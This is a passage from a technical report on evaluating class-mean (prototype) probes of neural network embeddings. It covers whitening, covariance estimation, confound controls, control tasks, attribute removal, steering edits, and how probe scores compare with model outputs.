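where d is again the difference between the true class means. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the boundary lies halfway between them, the error rate is H(m/2). The plain prototype rule uses w = d. Whitening uses w = Σ⁻¹d, which reaches √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), the largest separation that any weight vector can achieve. It gives little weight to directions in which the classes vary widely, and this removes the excess signal-noise overlap.

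Li and colleagues estimated how much separation the plain class-mean direction loses in CLIP and the similar SigLIP encoders. The best mixture of this direction with one computed from the class names achieved, on average, 55% of the maximum separation. The class-mean direction is itself one of these mixtures, so on average it achieves at most 55%.

The same issue arises when researchers compare two probe directions with each other. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compared a logistic-regression probe trained on one dataset with another trained on the dataset used for testing. They replaced the ordinary cosine between the directions w and v with

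wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test data. Here the covariance is not inverted, because a difference between two directions matters only where the data vary.

On truthfulness datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 44% for ordinary cosine. On general language benchmarks, it explained 94%, compared with 6% for ordinary cosine. A low ordinary cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things. The measure was less accurate when the reference direction was a difference in means, explaining 79% of the variation on the truthfulness datasets.

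### Why whitening fails with few examples

A covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has 131,328 distinct entries. Ten labelled examples, five per class, leave eight independent deviations after the researcher subtracts the two class means. The estimated variance is zero in at least 504 directions, so the matrix has no inverse. In a 1-shot test, each example equals its own class mean, so the whole estimate is zero.

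Whitening still performs poorly when there is barely enough data to invert the covariance matrix. With exact class means and Gaussian classes, a covariance estimate based on ν independent deviations in q coordinates preserves on average (ν − q + 2)/(ν + 1) of the squared class separation that the true covariance would give. For 512 coordinates, preserving half of it takes 1,024 labelled examples. The large gain from whitening on conflicting instructions came from a test with 5,000 labelled trials.

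Knowing the covariance exactly would still not make whitening safe, because the prototypes are noisy too. Suppose an embedding has 32 directions with variance 1 and 480 with variance 0.01. The class means are 2 apart in one of the wide directions and 0.2 apart in one of the narrow ones. With the true covariance, the approximate accuracies are:

| Shots | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
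|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 20 | 77% | 70% |
| 100 | 82% | 82% |
| 500 | 84% | 90% |
| Exact means | 84% | 92% |

Whitening gives the useful narrow direction as much weight as the wide one. With fewer than about 100 shots, however, the amplified noise from the other 479 directions outweighs the extra signal.

### Estimating the covariance anyway

*Pooling* combines the deviations from all classes into one estimate, on the assumption that the classes have the same shape. It helps most when there are many classes. Two examples from each of 100 classes give 100 independent deviations, whereas a yes-or-no test with sixteen examples per class gives only 30. The benefits reported on many-class benchmarks therefore don't carry over to a yes-or-no test with the same number of examples per class.

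Li and colleagues provide such a benchmark, using ten image datasets and five frozen encoders. Their covariance-aware classifier pools the covariance and adds a score based on the class name, so it is not a pure comparison of distances. A fairer comparison is with class means mixed with class-name embeddings. Li and colleagues chose the mixing ratio on the test labels, which gives the best accuracy that any single ratio could achieve. These are averages over the 45 pairings of dataset and encoder that had enough images for every number of shots:

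| Shots | Class means | Class means and names, best ratio | Pooled covariance and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 69.7% | 57.8% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| 8 | 67.6% | 74.0% | 75.7% |
| 16 | 71.3% | 75.5% | 79.2% |

With two shots, the covariance-aware classifier was even less accurate than using the class names alone (64.8%). With eight or more shots, it was more accurate than the best mixture, so its advantage there can't come just from the names.

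Altered copies of the same image are a poor substitute for new images. When the researchers estimated the covariance from ten crops of one image per class, accuracy was 19 points lower than with only the names. The crops show how an embedding changes with framing, but not how it varies between members of a class.

*Shrinkage* mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix, which represents a round cloud. The mixture always has an inverse and limits how far whitening can enlarge narrow directions. *Project and Mix* (Goswami, Magistri and colleagues, 2026) uses (N − 1)Σ + tr(Σ)I, where N is the total number of examples and tr(Σ) is the total variance. A direction that holds a share r of the total variance then gets a weight proportional to 1/(1 + (N − 1)r). For a direction with 10% of the variance, the weight is 0.53 with ten examples and 0.006 with 1,600, compared with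 almost 1 for a direction with hardly any variance. The rule therefore stays fairly close to the plain prototype rule when there are few examples and approaches full whitening as examples accumulate.

On frozen CLIP embeddings, Goswami and colleagues found this classifier more accurate than plain class means on every dataset. They also report that it was less effective with few examples per class, because the covariance estimates were unstable.

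*Unlabelled data* may be the best source when only the labels are scarce. For two equally common classes, the covariance of all the embeddings together is

Σ_total = Σ + ¼ddᵀ.

If w = Σ⁻¹d, then Σ_total·w = d(1 + ¼d·w), a multiple of d. So Σ_total⁻¹d points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹d, and with exact class means the two whitened rules assign the same labels. The covariance for a test with ten labelled photographs can therefore be estimated from ten thousand unlabelled ones. The unlabelled photographs need to resemble the query photographs, because a different collection may vary in other ways. They don't reduce the noise in the prototypes, so adding shrinkage is still sensible.

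Some methods combine whitened (Mahalanobis) distance with length normalization or cosine distance. *MahaVar* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, describes an earlier method that scales embeddings to length 1 before computing Mahalanobis distances, so that they fit the Gaussian assumption better. *HyCal* (2026) uses cosine and Mahalanobis distance together, arguing that they capture independent information. Its proof assumes a model in which cosine depends only on an angle and Mahalanobis distance only on a radius, so the independence follows largely from this assumption.

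### Choosing and reporting a distance

If a score changes with the choice of distance, it depends on both the encoder and the distance. Euclidean accuracy depends on the encoder's coordinates, whereas Mahalanobis accuracy, with exact means and covariance, stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the embeddings. Mahalanobis accuracy therefore measures how well a linear rule can predict the attribute, while Euclidean accuracy measures whether examples cluster around their class means in the encoder's own coordinates. Researchers should decide which of these they want to test before choosing a distance.

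Trying several distances and keeping the best inflates the score, as choosing the best layer does. So if the aim is to decide whether one attribute is detectable, it is best to fix the distance in advance, especially with few labels. If the encoder was trained with a particular distance, that is the natural choice. Otherwise, a reasonable default is Euclidean distance on coordinates standardised with unlabelled data.

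Reporting several distances makes more sense when comparing encoders, because a single distance may favour the encoder whose training used it. It can also help to explain a low score:

- If cosine accuracy rises after centring, a shared offset was hiding the attribute.
- If Euclidean accuracy rises after standardising, a few large coordinates were probably dominating the distances.
- If only whitening helps, and there are enough data to estimate the covariance, the attribute is readable by a linear rule but overlaps with other variation.

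## Controls and interventions: what a high or low score shows

A precisely measured prototype score can still have more than one explanation. If class means separate photographs of people with glasses from photographs of people without them, the encoder may represent glasses, or it may represent age, which differs between the two groups. If the class means don't separate the groups, the embeddings may lack the attribute, or another probe may still find it. Control experiments help distinguish these explanations. Researchers have to change the embeddings and check whether the output changes to learn whether the model uses the attribute.

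### High scores from a correlated property

A prototype test responds to any difference between the averages of the two groups. Suppose a language model writes ten programs for an easy problem, eight of which work, and ten for a hard problem, two of which work. Someone who knows only which problem each program addresses can rank working programs above broken ones with an AUROC of 0.80. An embedding that encodes only the problem could therefore score well on a test for correctness.

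Centring within groups removes this advantage. The researcher subtracts from each embedding the mean of all the embeddings for the same problem. Write the embedding of a working program as a + d plus noise and that of a broken program as a plus noise, where a depends on the problem and d is the effect of correctness. The easy problem supplies 80% of the working programs and 20% of the broken ones, so the uncentred class means differ by

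d + 0.6(a_easy − a_hard).

After centring, they differ by 0.64d. The distance between the class means has shrunk, but its direction now depends only on correctness.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used this control on diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence. They counted a program as correct if it passed its unit tests, and kept only problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt. They averaged each attempt's activations over the response tokens and subtracted the mean for that problem. They then computed the difference-in-means direction on some problems and tested it on others. For DiffuCoder-7B, the direction ranked passing attempts above failing attempts at the same problem with an AUROC of 0.842. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they picked the best layer using the same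 95 attempts, which came from only 19 problems.

Centring doesn't remove properties that vary with the attribute within a group. For example, failing programs might be longer or clumsier than passing ones. Miglani and colleagues therefore also tested programs that differed by one small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=". The AUROC was 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. Style can't easily explain these results, but they are well below 0.842.

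Centring can also remove the attribute being tested. Centring by person, which subtracts each person's mean embedding, works for glasses because the same person can be photographed with and without them. Eye colour hardly varies between photographs of one person, so centring would remove it. For such attributes a researcher has to match the two groups instead, for example by choosing people of similar age and sex in similar poses. Matching controls only for properties that the researcher thought of and could label.

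A correlated property can hide a signal as well as create one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used activations from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. Across questions, the activations added little to what question difficulty already predicted, but they did separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

Sometimes the correlated property is part of the model's own processing. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and only indirectly whether its answer is true. Activations for false answers that drew on knowledge about the subject largely overlapped with those for true answers, while activations for false answers that didn't draw on such knowledge formed distinct clusters. If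 a test set contains mostly the second kind of false answer, class means can score well on "truth" and still miss the more convincing errors of the first kind.

### High scores from the input alone

A frozen model computes its embedding from the input, so the embedding can't hold more information about an attribute of the input than the input does. But the model can make that information easier to read. To check whether it has, a researcher runs the same test on the raw input, such as pixel values or word counts, and on a copy of the network with random weights. In the face experiments, the test reached an AUROC of 80% with random weights.

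In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe was 98.2% accurate at telling which questions concerned events after the model's training cutoff. Features of the text alone gave 94% to 95% accuracy, because the year mentioned in the question is almost enough to tell. Using activations to predict whether the model's answer was correct improved on the best prompt-based prediction by at most 3 percentage points, and was 2.5 points worse on one group of questions.

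A result from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, holds up much better under this control. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. A logistic-regression probe, tested on forms of argument absent from its training data, had an AUROC of 0.964. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave 0.759, and a separate text encoder gave 0.642. The probe still reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones in a different order.

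They also designed a task in which the candidate answer contains no clue about whether it is true. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to check a statement about its final position. Each false position is the true endpoint of some other path, so true and false positions are equally common. A probe that received only the candidate position scored exactly 0.500. A probe of the model's activations scored 0.70 on short paths and 0.58 on long ones. These modest scores are more convincing than a higher score would be on a test set with obvious clues.

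Another kind of input control is to probe a different model's embeddings of the same inputs. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a particular model would answer it correctly. On standard evaluations, the model's own activations were no better for this than activations from other models. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. So a successful probe of this kind may detect which questions are hard for language models in general, without using any information specific to the model under test. The result doesn't show that the property is missing from the model's activations, since several models can encode the same thing.

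### High scores from arbitrary labels

A flexible probe may succeed because it can learn almost any labelling. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure this ability by giving each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising which label each word has. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, is therefore better evidence than the real-task accuracy alone.

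Unlike ordinary label shuffling, control tasks give every repeat of an item the same random label. This matters even for class means, which have no weights to tune. For example, a face encoder might represent ten people as unit vectors at right angles to one another, with hardly any variation between photographs of the same person. If we label five of the people positive at random and use one photograph of each person as the support set, a new photograph of a positive person is at a squared distance of about 0.8 from the positive prototype and 1.2 from the negative one, so the test scores 100% on a meaningless attribute.

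With ten new people, the score drops to 50%. A test for glasses would go wrong in the same way if five of the ten people always wore them and all ten appeared in both the support and query sets. A high control-task score suggests that examples overlap in this way. A low score rules out memorisation but, like an ordinary permutation test, doesn't rule out confounds such as age.

For more complicated systems that contain prototypes, we can also ask whether the content of the prototypes matters. Tao, Won and Choi (2026), in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, studied a system that recognises objects after someone has scanned them. The scan provides labelled photographs and a three-dimensional shape. One part compares a new photograph with the mean embedding of each object's photographs. A second part, a small trained network, converts the photograph's embedding into 45 numbers and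 compares them with a 45-number description of each object's shape. The system then combines the two scores.

Adding the second part made the system more accurate, which seems to show that shape information helps. To check, Tao and colleagues replaced the shape descriptions with ones from randomly generated shapes. In another version they permuted the real descriptions, so that every object received a different object's shape. They retrained the small network each time. With embeddings from DINOv2-giant, the accuracies on three collections of objects were as follows:

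| System | T-LESS | HOPE | Industrial parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean image embeddings only | 56.0% | 39.9% | 80.3% |
| Combined, real shapes | 59.1% | 42.1% | 86.0% |
| Combined, random shapes | 58.8% | 42.4% | 86.8% |
| Combined, permuted shapes | 58.6% | 42.3% | 87.3% |

The real shapes were never more than 0.5 points better than either replacement, and on the industrial parts they were worse. Most of the gain came from training the small network on labelled photographs, which would work with any set of distinct target vectors. To check that permutation can lower accuracy, Tao and colleagues also permuted the mean image embeddings, which the system compares directly with photographs. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 2%.

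The content of prototypes can still matter. On HOPE, the small network by itself was 2.8 points more accurate with the real shapes than with permuted ones, though the advantage disappeared in the combined score and with a second image encoder. Tao and colleagues also tested a published image classifier whose prototypes reflect the meanings of its categories. Permuting the prototypes and retraining the whole network reduced accuracy from 57.1% to 50.0%.

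Permuting the prototypes adds no information in a plain two-class test, because the only possible permutation swaps the two class means and so turns, for example, 80% accuracy into 20%. The control is useful for methods that train a layer around the prototypes, such as the "prototypical probes" for audio, because that layer can compensate for prototypes with no meaningful content.

### Low scores and stronger readers

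The clearest reason to distrust a low score is a second reader that succeeds on the same embeddings. In their work on removing attributes from face embeddings, Öztürk and colleagues tried logistic regression, a neural network with four hidden layers, nearest neighbours, and a support vector classifier with a curved boundary. They trained each one on one collection of photographs and tested it on another. Before and after LEACE, the edit that gives the two classes equal means, the balanced accuracies for gender were:

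| Embeddings | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| After LEACE | 48.0% | 96.0% |

The neural network's accuracy didn't fall at all after LEACE, but someone who tried only logistic regression would conclude that LEACE had removed gender. Even in the unedited embeddings (first row), logistic regression failed to detect most of the gender information that the neural network detected.

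No reader was always the most accurate. In one variant of the removal method, the neural network scored 50.0% and logistic regression 50.8%, but nearest neighbours reached 64.3%. In another variant, the classifier used to train the removal method was at most 51.8% accurate, while a neural network trained afterwards was at least 62.2% accurate. Accuracy also depended on the reader's training data. For one setting of the final method, accuracy at telling four ethnic groups apart rose from 36.2% to 53.4% when Öztürk and colleagues trained the readers on photographs of different people from the test collection.

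They give a formula that explains why success and failure are unequal evidence. If H is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing an embedding, and L is a reader's average log loss on new data, then

information about the attribute in the embedding ≥ H − L.

For two equally common classes, H is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If a reader has a log loss of 0.50, the embedding therefore contains at least 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) of information. A reader that always answers "50%" has a log loss of 0.69, which gives a lower bound of zero. A better reader could raise the bound. But picking the best of several readers inflates the score, as picking the best layer does, so Öztürk and colleagues treated scores up to 52.5% as close to chance for gender.

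A stronger probe can't help if the researcher saved the wrong vector. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test whether a patient's recorded race could be recovered from the activations of a language model that summarised hospital records. Extra training brought the probes close to chance on the activation at the last token of the prompt, but race remained substantially more recoverable from the average activation over the same prompt.

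Differences between support and query examples can also lower a score. Tao and colleagues computed class means from photographs with the background cut out. On HOPE, with DINOv2-giant as the encoder, these means classified 83.2% of new photographs correctly when the backgrounds were replaced with white, but only 39.9% of the same photographs with their real backgrounds. With MetaCLIP-H, the accuracies were 87.9% and 74.5%. Only the backgrounds differed between the two tests of each encoder, so a researcher who saw just the 39.9% might blame DINOv2-giant for a problem that came mostly from the choice of examples.

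### Recoverable, or laid out along one direction

If a neural network finds an attribute that class means miss, the embedding contains the attribute in a form that is harder to read out. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, call an attribute "probe-recoverable" if some probe can recover it, and say it shows "structured leakage" at level r if positions along some single direction have a correlation of at least r with it.

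For a yes-or-no attribute present in a share p of examples, a correlation of r along a direction means that the class means are

|r|σ/√(p(1 − p))

apart along it, where σ is the standard deviation of all the embeddings in that direction. With balanced classes this is 2|r|σ. The separation is zero in every direction exactly when the class means are equal, which is also the condition in the equal-means theorem. In the earlier four-corner example, the correlation is zero along every line even though the attribute is fully recoverable.

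The correlation also gives a rough estimate of how accurate a threshold on that direction would be. Replacing B with r² in the earlier accuracy formula for whitened embeddings gives an accuracy of 58% for r = 0.2, 69% for r = 0.44, and 91% for r = 0.8.

Bingham and colleagues show that the layout depends on the embedding method as well as the data. They took survey and census records, left out sensitive attributes such as age and income, and embedded the remaining answers in several ways. One coordinate from a self-organising map, a grid of reference points fitted to the data, had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with an omitted attribute. When five other methods embedded the same records, no direction had a correlation above 0.44. So a prototype test could succeed on one embedding and do poorly on another embedding of the same records.

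### Does the model use the attribute?

Models keep a lot of information that their current task doesn't require. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, but linear probes of the activations recovered almost every scene attribute tested with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of the background objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role.

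To test for a causal role, a researcher edits the activations while the model runs and observes its output. Let v be the difference-in-means direction scaled to length 1, and let m be the midpoint between the class means. The two standard edits to an activation h are

removal: h′ = h − [v·(h − m)]v

addition: h′ = h + αv.

Removal moves every activation to the same position along the direction and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. In the report's first worked example, v is (1, 0) and m is (1.5, 1), so the query (2, 5) becomes (1.5, 5) and both prototypes become (1.5, 1). Addition moves every activation towards the positive class, or towards the negative class if α is negative.

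If the model needs the attribute and reads it from this direction, removing the direction should damage the behaviour that depends on the attribute. This effect needs to be compared with the effect of removing another direction. A random direction is a weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions it carries on average only 1/4,096 of the variance, and removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control is the difference-in-means direction of an unrelated attribute, provided that direction carries similar variance. Even then, removing a direction erases everything else the model represents along it. If age and glasses share a direction, a change in behaviour after removal could be due to either.

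An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous. A language model may hold the attribute at other tokens, and later layers can copy it back from there. The model may also use the attribute through a curved boundary that the class means don't reveal. Removing the direction at every token and layer can reduce the first problem, but it may do more unrelated damage.

Addition tests whether moving along the direction is enough to change the output. It worked cleanly in the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues, and it often changed answers about truth in the experiments of Marks and Tegmark. Miglani and colleagues had much less success with code. DiffuCoder solved 43.3% of problems without edits and 42.9% on average after a push in a random direction. Pushing towards passing programs lowered the solve rate to 38.8%, and pushing towards failing programs lowered it to 29.8%.

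The last figure suggests that the model responds to something along this direction, since random pushes of the same length did almost no harm. But it doesn't show that the model uses the direction as a measure of correctness. Miglani and colleagues point out that broken programs need different repairs, such as a new boundary condition or another algorithm, and one average direction can't supply all of them. A push can still break working code. In another experiment, on 30 problems, the model solved 15 without an edit, 14 after a push towards passing programs and 5 after a push towards failing ones.

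In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun studied when adding such a direction works. Braun used 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of language model assistants, with two possible answers to each question. The direction for each dataset was the average difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations for the two answers. Adding it can shift behaviour on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many individual questions.

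Two measurements on the activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably. The first was how closely the differences for individual questions agreed in direction with their average, measured by mean cosine. If every difference is first scaled to length 1, this mean cosine equals the length of the average, which is close to 1 when nearly all the differences point the same way and small when they mostly cancel. The second was how well the two classes separated along the line between their means, which is close to what prototype accuracy measures. A high prototype score therefore makes it more likely that addition will work, at least for this model and these behaviours.

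Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts. They produced noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, yet those directions worked about equally well, so success with one direction doesn't show that it is *the* direction the model uses. The thesis attributes unreliable cases to the simplicity of the method, which adds the same vector to every activation even when the behaviour has a more complicated representation.

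### Comparison with the model's own answers

Probing is most interesting when it finds something that the model's answers don't show. The small model that Villuri and colleagues tested seems to be a good example. When asked whether each of the 1,200 conclusions followed, it answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while the probe's AUROC was 0.964.

Before answering, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes". This margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. But the margin was always positive, favoring "yes" even for invalid conclusions. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

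The margin is a linear score of the last activation, with weights that the model already contains, which makes it a natural baseline for a prototype test. Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to distinguish three situations. If both do well but the model's answers don't, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe does well, the model computes the attribute but doesn't express it. If both are near chance, the probe has found no hidden attribute. The gap narrowed as models got larger. The probe scored 0.964 and the margin 0.887 in the smallest model, compared with 0.989 and 0.980 in one with 8 billion parameters.

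Other studies support the critics' view that much of what probes find is also visible in the output. For DiffuCoder, the model's confidence in its tokens predicted passing programs about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.838 against 0.842. For Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence predicted them better than the probe, at 0.703 against 0.677. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models.

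Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, conclude the opposite, that a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its answers reflect. They computed the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers from only 50 multiple-choice questions, then chose the answer furthest along this direction. On a science test, this raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 48% to 80%. But the 48% may understate how much information is in the model's output, because the baseline scored the probability of each answer's wording separately, without showing the model all the options together.

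The direction did not improve accuracy when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction from the science test to pick one. The picks were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the answer the model wrote by always choosing the most probable token. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the result to the difference in format between short exam answers and free-form replies.

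Other evidence also supports probing. In Carmichael's study, no reading of the output recovered more than 60.3% of the signal, leaving about 40% unrecovered. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) used a linear model on activations to estimate economic statistics for regions and companies. With a few dozen labelled examples, it was often more accurate than the language model's written estimates, particularly for less common statistics. Some of that advantage could come from correcting a consistent bias in the written numbers, much as a new threshold corrected the "yes" answers. But the method was also more accurate for statistics on which it had no labels. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to output-based signals raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model.

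On another task in that study, the gains over the output were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output baseline was already close to perfect. Even very informative activations could not have added much, so small gains in such a case are weak evidence against a probe.

Part of the disagreement comes from testing different kinds of property. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* distinguishes a model's own decision, such as whether to refuse, from the correctness of its answer. The late activations produce the decision, so they must encode it in some form. Correctness depends on the outside world, and a model can be wrong without representing that it is wrong. The model's output is the obvious baseline for a probe of its decision. For an attribute such as glasses, which nobody asked the model to report, the researcher can ask the model about it and compare the yes–no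 margin with the prototype score. If the two agree, the attribute is still encoded but is not hidden.

### Reading a pattern of scores

| Pattern of scores | What it supports | What it does not support | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means high, raw input or untrained network equally high | The examples are easy to separate | Training made the attribute easier to read | Match the two groups on surface features |
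| Class means high, but near chance after centring | The groups differ in another property | The attribute itself is readable from class means | Collect more examples that vary within each group |
| Class means high on real labels and on a control task | The embeddings identify repeated people, words or problems | The attribute generalises to new ones | Use different people, words or problems as queries |
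| Class means high after matching, near chance on a control task | The attribute, or an unmeasured companion, is readable from class means | The model uses it | Remove and add the direction |
| Class means near chance, linear probe high | A linear rule can read the attribute | The attribute clusters around its class means | Use more examples, or whiten the space |
| Linear probes near chance, neural network or nearest neighbours high | The attribute is recoverable | It lies along a single direction | Check for confounds with matched groups |
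| Every reader near chance | These readers found nothing in this vector | The model lacks the attribute | Try other layers, tokens and pooling rules |
| Class means high, removal changes behaviour more than comparable edits | The model uses something along the direction | That something is the attribute alone | Test other attributes that share the direction |
| Class means high, edits have no effect | The attribute is readable here | The model never uses it | Edit other tokens and layers |
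| Class means high, the model's answers near chance | The answers leave out readable information | The model's output contains no trace of it | Compare with the yes–no margin |
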